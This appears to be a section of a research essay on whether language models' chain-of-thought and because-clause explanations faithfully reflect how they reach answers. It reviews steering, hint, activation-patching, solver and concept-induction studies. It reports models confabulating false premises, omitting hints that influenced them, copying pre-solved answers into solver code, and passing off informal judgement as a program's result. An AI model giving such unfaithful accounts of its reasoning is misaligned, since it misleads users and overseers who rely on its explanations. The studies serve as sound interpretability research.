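Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's written reasoning produces the answer that follows it, using five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last point before the written reasoning began. They then averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the averages. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new question can be scored by how closely its activations point that way.

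The scores predicted the final answer very well. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. For questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. For questions about sports it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. It was lowest for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, got 65.4% of the deductions right without written reasoning and 89.6% with it, so the models seem to have worked out those answers while writing.

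Being able to predict an answer does not prove that the model has settled on it. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the activations along the same direction while the model was writing, which often reversed the answer. A push of equal size in an unrelated direction did so less often. They then looked at the reasoning that accompanied the wrong answers and found two revealing patterns:

- **Confabulation:** the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. In a question about sports, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
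- **Non-entailment:** the premises are true, but the answer does not follow from them.

In the second case, the answer changed although the written reasons did not support the change, so those reasons cannot have determined the answer.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering the model until it had given its answer, so they may have influenced the choice of the final word directly instead of an earlier decision. They also had little success steering a model specifically trained to reason before answering. The results are good evidence that small models often have an answer ready before they explain it, but much weaker evidence about current reasoning models.

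An ontology checker would detect a conclusion that does not follow from its premises if the translation is accurate, and it would detect the false premise about Messi if the ontology ruled it out. It could not detect that a model had reached the right answer first and then written a sound argument for it, because that argument would pass every logical test.

### Reasons that a model leaves out

Much of the evidence that written reasoning is unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and look at cases where the model switches to B. If the written reasoning does not mention the professor, they count it as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this with three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful by this standard.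 They argue that the standard is wrong because a short text cannot report everything that influenced a large computation. An explanation that omits a cause may still be accurate about the causes it includes, and they call such an explanation incomplete.

They support this in three ways. First, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

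Secondly, they generated up to 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. If c of n explanations mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With the professor's hint, one model reached about 90% for k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models were leaving something out, but this number can only go up as k grows. If 8 explanations out of 128 mention the hint, the chance is 6% for one explanation and 67% for sixteen. A user normally sees one. It is more telling that the rise almost disappeared when the hint took the form of hidden metadata or a mark beside the suggested option, which suggests that the small models rarely acknowledge such hints at all.

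The third test is the most convincing. It separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer:

- **Directly:** keep the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, add the hint to the question, and measure how much more likely the hinted answer becomes.
- **Through the reasoning:** keep the question without the hint, but insert the reasoning that the model wrote when it had seen the hint, and measure the same thing.

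With the professor's hint, the second effect was clearly above zero for all three models and all three datasets. The reasoning therefore passed on some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. One weakness is that the language model used to judge whether a text mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36% and found only 31% of the mentions. The results still held when the researchers used only texts that did not contain the hint's words.

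I think Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, but it can still matter a great deal to the reader. MYCIN's explanations showed doctors that its conclusion rested partly on their own suggestion. Someone using a language model would likewise want to know that its answer was based on a professor's opinion.

Their defence does not apply to because-clauses. Written reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it, as the third test shows, but a because-clause comes afterwards and cannot influence that answer unless developers change the set-up, for instance by training the model with a verifier that checks its reasons. The clause could still be an accurate but incomplete description of what the model did. If a model relied on both bacterial infections and pathogens, the clause from J2 would describe half of what it did, but checking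 this would require looking inside the model.

### Changing an intermediate step

Researchers have developed ways to do this with two-hop questions, which need two facts in succession. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer, Yoko Ono, depends on a "bridge entity", John Lennon, whom the question never names. J1 has a similar structure, because "pathogen" appears in neither the question about pneumonia nor the answer.

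A first test is whether the bridge appears inside the model at all. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) measured whether a model's internal recall of the right singer was stronger when the prompt contained a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" than when it described someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, strong evidence of the bridge had built up by the fifth layer, and the final answer became more likely only after that. Results like these show that a step is present and where to look for it, but the model might still not use it to produce the answer.

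Researchers can test whether the model uses the step by changing it and checking whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". They suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the step, because random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. They also found that the two-step process ran alongside a shortcut, so "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes only part of how the model reached its answer.

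Lindsey and colleagues tried something similar with a medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for it, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the explanation "it asked about her vision because it suspected preeclampsia" seems faithful. But this is a single case, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

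In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured how often such a change has the predicted effect. They gave models facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and asked questions that required two to six of these facts. The model had to write down each intermediate name. They then took activations from a run in which one step led to a different name and inserted them where the model wrote that step in the original run. They counted a success only if the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

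In Qwen3-4B, this worked for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activations at a random position. Changing the original fact inside the model worked 83% of the time, roughly the most one could expect. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its written steps much less. The success rate was 68.4% for two-step questions and 29.7% for six-step questions, so on long questions most of the model's stated steps did not have the predicted effect on the answer.

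Many researchers use an easier test: they edit the written step and let the model continue. On the same questions, this changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, about 11 percentage points more often than the harder test did. The gap was largest for the easiest questions, at 20 points. This may be because a model can read and use the edited text even if its original answer did not depend on that step. Results from text editing are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often the answer depends on the written step.

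Sometimes a model answers without writing any steps to edit. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of a set of two-hop questions without writing any reasoning. This rose to 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the question. For Claude Opus 4, the figure rose from 17% to 31%. An ontology could supply a two-step derivation for each of these correct answers, but there would be no written reasoning from the model to compare it with.

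### From named entities to classes

The steps in J1 and J2 are about classes, not individual people or places. The closest study of such steps is *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024), which asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The models can't answer from memory because "daxable" is an invented word. By strict logic, the answer depends only on whether robins are birds.

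The models' answers did depend on this, but the models were also more likely to answer yes when the two classes were similar. Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for the part of the activations that represents "B is a kind of A" and replaced it with the corresponding part from another question. The answer changed as predicted in 80–85% of cases. They repeated the test with pairs in which class membership and similarity conflict, where B is either an unusual kind of A or resembles A without being a kind of it. For example, a bee is very similar to a bird by their measure. The success rate dropped to 63–67% on these pairs. With a different measure of similarity, the drop was much smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%.

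This suggests that a justification can include the right classes and still misdescribe how a model connects them. Axiom a5 applies equally to every bacterial infection, but a model may be more likely to apply the same rule to pneumonia than to tooth decay, because tooth decay is less like a typical infectious disease.

### How to test the pneumonia explanation

None of these studies tested explanations derived from an ontology, and no other published study appears to have done so, although one may exist. The methods above suggest how someone could test such explanations.

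The question should have more than two possible answers, because almost any damage to the model's activations might turn a yes into a no. It would be better to ask the model what kind of disease bacterial pneumonia is, and to replace its representation of "pathogen" with its representation of "toxin" from a question about lead poisoning. If the model follows J1, it should then call pneumonia a form of poisoning.

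The name of the disease should also not reveal the middle step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excludes questions whose bridge is easy to guess from a name, such as a question about the country of the University of Washington. The name "bacterial pneumonia" practically contains the middle step of J2, so Legionnaires' disease, which is also a bacterial pneumonia, would be a better choice.

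The researchers would then need controls. Inserting "toxin" at a random position should rarely have the same effect. Replacing "pathogen" with "pathogen" from a different question should have no effect, because only the concept should matter. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a control like the second, on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Inserting the same entity from a different context left the answer unchanged in more than 98% of cases.

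Finally, they would do the same with "bacterial infection", the middle step of J2. The two results together could be read as follows:

| Changing "pathogen" changes the answer | Changing "bacterial infection" changes the answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model relies on something like J1. |
| No | Yes | The model relies on something like J2. |
| Yes | Yes | The model needs both steps, or represents the two concepts in much the same way. |
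| No | No | Either step is enough without the other, or the model uses neither. |

The last row does not refute the two explanations, because a model that could reach the answer by either route would give the same result. Similarly, removing an axiom from J1 in the ontology does not break the conclusion, because J2 still supports it. To test the explanations, the researchers would have to change both concepts at once. If the answer still stayed the same, neither justification would be a good description of what the model did.

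Even a clear result would apply to only one model and one question. The test also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. The explanation method's main practical advantage was that it did not need this access. Without it, outsiders can still measure whether because-clauses predict a model's later answers, but a good score would not show that the model had followed the steps in the clause.

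## Methods that tie the derivation to the model

Developers can connect a derivation to the language model's computation by letting the reasoner produce the answer, attaching the ontology's classes to the model's internal activations, or training the model so that its written reasons agree with a verifier's output. Each approach makes only part of the process faithful.

### Letting the reasoner produce the answer

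The most direct solution is to let the reasoner determine the answer and use the language model only to translate the question. In the pneumonia example, the model would translate the question into BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease, and the reasoner would look for a derivation. If it found one, the system would answer yes and print the derivation. Using a model that answers yes to every question containing the word "bacterial" would then not affect the system's answer.

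Two systems from 2023 are early examples of this design. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divided the work into three stages:

1. A language model turns the problem into formulas for one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem.
2. The solver works out the answer.
3. A fixed rule or a language model puts the result into words.

With GPT-4, Logic-LM answered 78.9% of the FOLIO questions correctly, compared with 70.6% when GPT-4 reasoned in writing. On PrOntoQA, a set of simple artificial deductions, GPT-4's written reasoning scored higher, at 98.8% against 83.2% for Logic-LM. These figures are too old to describe current models, but Logic-LM's design is still in use.

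*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes the other system, Faithful CoT. Its language model writes English comments mixed with program code, and an interpreter runs the code to get the answer. For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", the model wrote that a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³ and water has a density of 1 g/cm³. It added a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The interpreter compared the two densities and returned "no".

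These derivations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's, because the system prints the steps it ran. They also explain wrong answers, which a separate reasoner can only refute. In one of Logic-LM's errors, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve. A user who sees that constraint in the derivation can tell where the mistake came from. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the formulas are correct, but faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense doesn't require this condition, because a derivation from a wrong formula is still an accurate account of how the solver reached its answer.

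However, the account starts with the formulas, so it doesn't show why GPT-4 wrote Dan > Eve or where the other model got the density of a pear. In a project summary with the same title as the paper, Callison-Burch, one of the researchers, says the open challenge is to make the translation stage interpretable too. The English comments in the code do not solve this, because the interpreter ignores them. Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code in their main experiments, so a comment could describe a step the program never performs.

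An answer of "uncertain" is even harder to trace, because the solver has no derivation to print. In an example from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge by reading *Walden*, because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. The user can't see that these two facts are missing.

A valid derivation may not be the one that produced the answer. Suppose the reasoner derives BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease through pathogens, as in J1, and the system answers yes. If a separate program then runs the deletion algorithm to find a justification, it may return J2, which goes through bacterial infections. To avoid this, the reasoner has to record the axioms it uses while answering, as Baader and colleagues' modified reasoner did.

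The system also has to report when the solver did not produce the answer. Logic-LM fell back on GPT-4's written reasoning whenever the formulas would not run. In the main results for law school admission questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran, so written reasoning produced about two thirds of the answers. Developers using an ontology would be tempted to do the same for every question that the axioms leave undetermined. Without this fallback, the system loses most of the language model's knowledge.

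### Models that solve the problem first

A language model may also do the solver's work before writing any formulas. Many current models write long notes before their final output. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined these notes in 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning problems. The models had instructions to write a program and leave the solving to it, but in 85% of the attempts they tried out or ruled out possible solutions in their notes, and in 77% the notes contained a complete answer.

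Most programs then worked out the answer again from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of it from the notes, which did the most damage when the notes were wrong:

| What the program did with the answer in the notes | Cases where that answer was wrong | Programs that were still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it without computing anything | 19 | 0 |
| Fixed some of its decisions in advance | 13 | 1 |
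| Searched in a way designed to find it | 2 | 2 |
| Ignored it | 84 | 27 |

When the notes were right, at least 93% of the programs in every row were correct, so checking the output does not reveal which programs copied their answer from the notes. A program that does a real search can also be wrong. Of the 84 such programs in the last row, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the notes, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing the notes or the program.

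The best remedy was to hide the details from the models. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the real values only to the finished program. The models then wrote 97% less text on solving the problem, with no loss of accuracy. Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of text devoted to solving by only about a quarter.

With a fixed ontology, the language model cannot write the answer into the axioms, but it can still translate the question in a way that leads to the answer it would give without the reasoner. Placeholders might help here too. A separate program could link "bacterial pneumonia" and "infectious disease" to classes in the ontology and show the model only "Is every K1 a K2?" The model would then write K1 ⊑ K2 without drawing on what it learned about pneumonia in training. The linking program could still make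 mistakes, because it has to work from the original words.

### Leaving the final decision to the model

Some developers use a reasoner but let the language model have the last word. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, did this for questions about contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model selects the relevant rules and arranges them as a small ontology, together with the facts of the case and a list of queries.
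2. It translates all this into a program for ErgoAI, a reasoner that can handle rules with exceptions.
3. The system discards the parts of the program that do not compile, and runs the queries.
4. The language model receives the ontology, the program and the query results, and decides whether the statement is entailed, contradicted or neutral.

The paper reports that LOGicalThought gave an overall improvement of 11.84% over the average of four simpler prompting methods, one of which did not show the model the rules. The improvement over the best of the four was 4.41%. Some of the stronger models gained nothing on some tasks. On contracts, for example, o3-mini scored 69.2% with LOGicalThought and 70.0% when given just the rules and a few solved examples.

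The query results accurately describe what ErgoAI derived, but they no longer determine the answer. The model can ignore them, and if the queries fail to compile, it answers without them. It can also present its own informal judgement as the program's result, which is the "scope laundering" that Wang and colleagues found with contracts.

Nananukul and colleagues treat logical rules in the model's written reasoning as direct evidence that the conclusion rests on the program. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a model can cite a rule without relying on it. Their own results also give reason for doubt. They had another language model judge the reasoning in cases where LOGicalThought and ordinary written reasoning led to different answers. In 28% of these cases, it considered LOGicalThought's reasoning correct although the final answer was wrong. Reversing a query result and checking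 whether the answer changes would be a better test.

### One reasoning sequence for answer and explanation

A language model can also produce both the answer and the explanation from the same intermediate text. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025), the model first writes a short reasoning sequence. It then receives the command "ANSWER" or "EXPLAIN". If H is the conversation so far, R is the reasoning sequence and the dot joins texts together, the two outputs are:

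- answer = LLM(H · R · "ANSWER")
- explanation = LLM(H · R · "EXPLAIN")

The model writes each output without seeing the other, so it cannot invent an explanation to suit its answer.

Cahlik and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to imitate simple classifiers. One classifier was a decision tree for mortgages. In the sequence 1,0,0,0,1, the first four digits are the results of comparisons, such as whether the applicant's income was above $110,000, and the last digit is the decision to issue the mortgage. Another classifier was an artificial decision tree with up to seven comparisons in a row.

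On the artificial tree, models trained without a reasoning sequence gave the right answer about half the time, which is no better than guessing. However, at least 97.5% of their explanations ended in the correct result. The explanations described the classifier well but often led to a different answer from the model's. With the reasoning sequence, the explanation and the answer agreed in at least 99.5% of cases. Between 12.5% and 28.5% of the answers were still wrong, but the explanations led to the same wrong results. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard requires this, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer must include the model's mistake.

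To test whether the models used the sequence, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped entries in the sequences of one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over to the explanations and the answers. But the sequence ends with the result, so the model could copy that last entry into its answer and ignore the comparisons before it. The paper does not report separately whether changing only a comparison changed the answer.

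Developers could adapt this method to an ontology by training a model to list axioms by label, such as "a4, a5", before it says whether bacterial pneumonia is infectious. A reasoner could check that these axioms entail the answer, and researchers could swap them for others to see whether the answer changes. The list should not include the answer, so that the model can't copy it. A successful test would show only that the answer depended on the listed axioms, not why the model listed them.

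### Attaching ontology classes to activations

Ontologies can also help to label what happens inside a neural network. The method is called concept induction, and *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) gives its formal definition. A program receives an ontology K, a set P of positive examples and a set N of negative examples. It then looks for a class expression E that meets two conditions:

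- K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P
- K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N

E(p) means that p belongs to the class E, and ⊭ means "does not entail". To label a unit in a network, researchers use inputs that strongly activate it as positive examples and inputs that activate it weakly or not at all as negative examples.

Suppose a unit in a language model responds to texts about tuberculosis, cholera and Legionnaires' disease, but not to texts about asthma, scurvy or influenza. In an ontology that classifies these diseases, the class InfectiousDisease includes the first three but also influenza, while BacterialInfection includes only the first three. If no class expression separates the two groups perfectly, a program can choose the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of examples that the expression sorts correctly. Here, the coverage is 6/6 for BacterialInfection and 5/6 for InfectiousDisease.

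The resulting label is only a hypothesis, because it may fit these examples by chance. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, therefore added a step that verifies it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used this approach on a network that recognises scenes such as streets and kitchens:

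1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations of 64 units in a layer near the end.
2. For each unit, the positive examples were the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that reached at most 20%.
3. A concept induction program, ECII, searched for a label. It used lists of the objects in each photograph and a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.
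4. They searched Google Images for the label and counted how many of the new pictures activated the unit.

Step 3 is feasible with so many classes because ECII calls a reasoner only once. The older system DL-Learner has to call one for every candidate expression, according to *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018).

Dalal and colleagues accepted a unit's label if at least 80% of the new pictures for that label activated the unit. Labels for 20 of the 64 units passed. One of them was "cross_walk": 165 of 186 new pictures of crosswalks (88.7%) activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels.

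This criterion ignores how often the unit responds to other things. If one picture in 20 shows a crosswalk, the chance that a picture that activates the unit shows one is

(0.05 × 0.887) / (0.05 × 0.887 + 0.95 × 0.289) ≈ 0.14

The unit therefore responds reliably to what its label describes, but an activation is weak evidence that the labelled thing is present. Dalal and colleagues suspect that the unit also responds to other parts of a road.

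Finding such labels does not strictly require a reasoner. Given lists of the objects in the photographs, GPT-4 found acceptable labels for 27 units, although only 14 of the labels were distinct, compared with 19 from concept induction. With a reasoner, however, anyone can check why a label fits the examples. The reasoner's labels are also classes in an ontology, so they can match the terms in a justification.

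Concept induction can faithfully describe which inputs activate a unit, but it does not show whether the network uses the concept assigned to that unit. Tests that detect an intermediate step inside a model have the same limitation. For example, units for BacterialInfection and InfectiousDisease should both respond to bacterial pneumonia, even if the model never infers one from the other. Researchers could instead use the labels to choose which activations to change in an experiment on J1 and J2.

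All these studies used image classifiers, and the method may be harder to apply to language models because a concept can be spread across many units. Dalal and colleagues looked at each unit separately and left combinations to later work. A newer study of agricultural images, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), points out that earlier work covered only the last dense layer and could identify objects but not visual properties. It instead uses measurements of small image patches and examines the network at three depths.

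### Training reasons to agree with a verifier

Developers can also change how the model learns to give reasons. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models on texts that consist of a problem, a written reason and a claim. A verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, supplies the correct label for the claim. During training, a small classifier tries to predict this label from the model's activations over the written reason. The training minimises the sum

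L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

The first term penalises errors in predicting the next word, the second penalises wrong claims, and the third penalises wrong predictions by the small classifier. The two λs weight the second and third terms.

In an artificial task with eight possible labels, a tiny model trained without the third term learned to write the correct claim every time. But the classifier predicted the label correctly from the written reason only 8.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the model was trained with the third term, the classifier was always right.

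To test whether the claim depended on the written reason, Ananthula and Kumarappan copied the activations over the reason in one text into another text with a different claim. Doing this after the first of the model's two layers changed the claim to match in 73–89% of cases, depending on the version of the training, compared with 31% without the third term. The training therefore seems to have strengthened the causal link between the reason and the claim, although each version was tested on only 64 pairs of texts. Inserting the activations after the last layer never changed the claim, as expected, because no later layer could pass the change on.

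On a task about computer code, by contrast, the written explanations described unrelated algorithms. The classifier still predicted facts about a program, such as its running time, with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without the third term. In one example, the code sorted a list, and the model correctly labelled its running time as O(n²), which means that it grows with the square of the list's length. But the explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass, with a running time of O(n). Only about 18% of the explanations that the researchers reviewed gave the right running time, whereas guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

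The experiment shows that a model's activations can contain the right information while its text is wrong. The text was wrong partly because the training data deliberately paired code with explanations of other code, so the result does not show that this kind of training makes good explanations worse. Increasing λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the text, because the classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data and the third term had nothing left to correct.

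Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest having the verifier check the text a model writes and basing the reward on that check. With an ontology, developers could reward a model for every because-clause that the reasoner accepts. This would make the clauses valid but not necessarily faithful. A model that answers yes to every question containing "bacterial" could earn the reward by adding the clause from J2 whenever the ontology supports it. To encourage faithful clauses, the reward would also have to depend on whether the answer changes when the reason changes.

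Another option in the paper is to prevent the model from attending to the problem while it writes the claim, leaving it only its activations over the explanation. The claim must then depend on the explanation, but not necessarily on its words. The model computed those activations with access to the whole problem, so they may carry information that is not in the text. A stricter design would pass only the text to a fresh run of the model, much as Creswell and Shanahan's system draws each inference without access to the question. The model could still add its own knowledge in that run, unlike a solver that receives only formulas.
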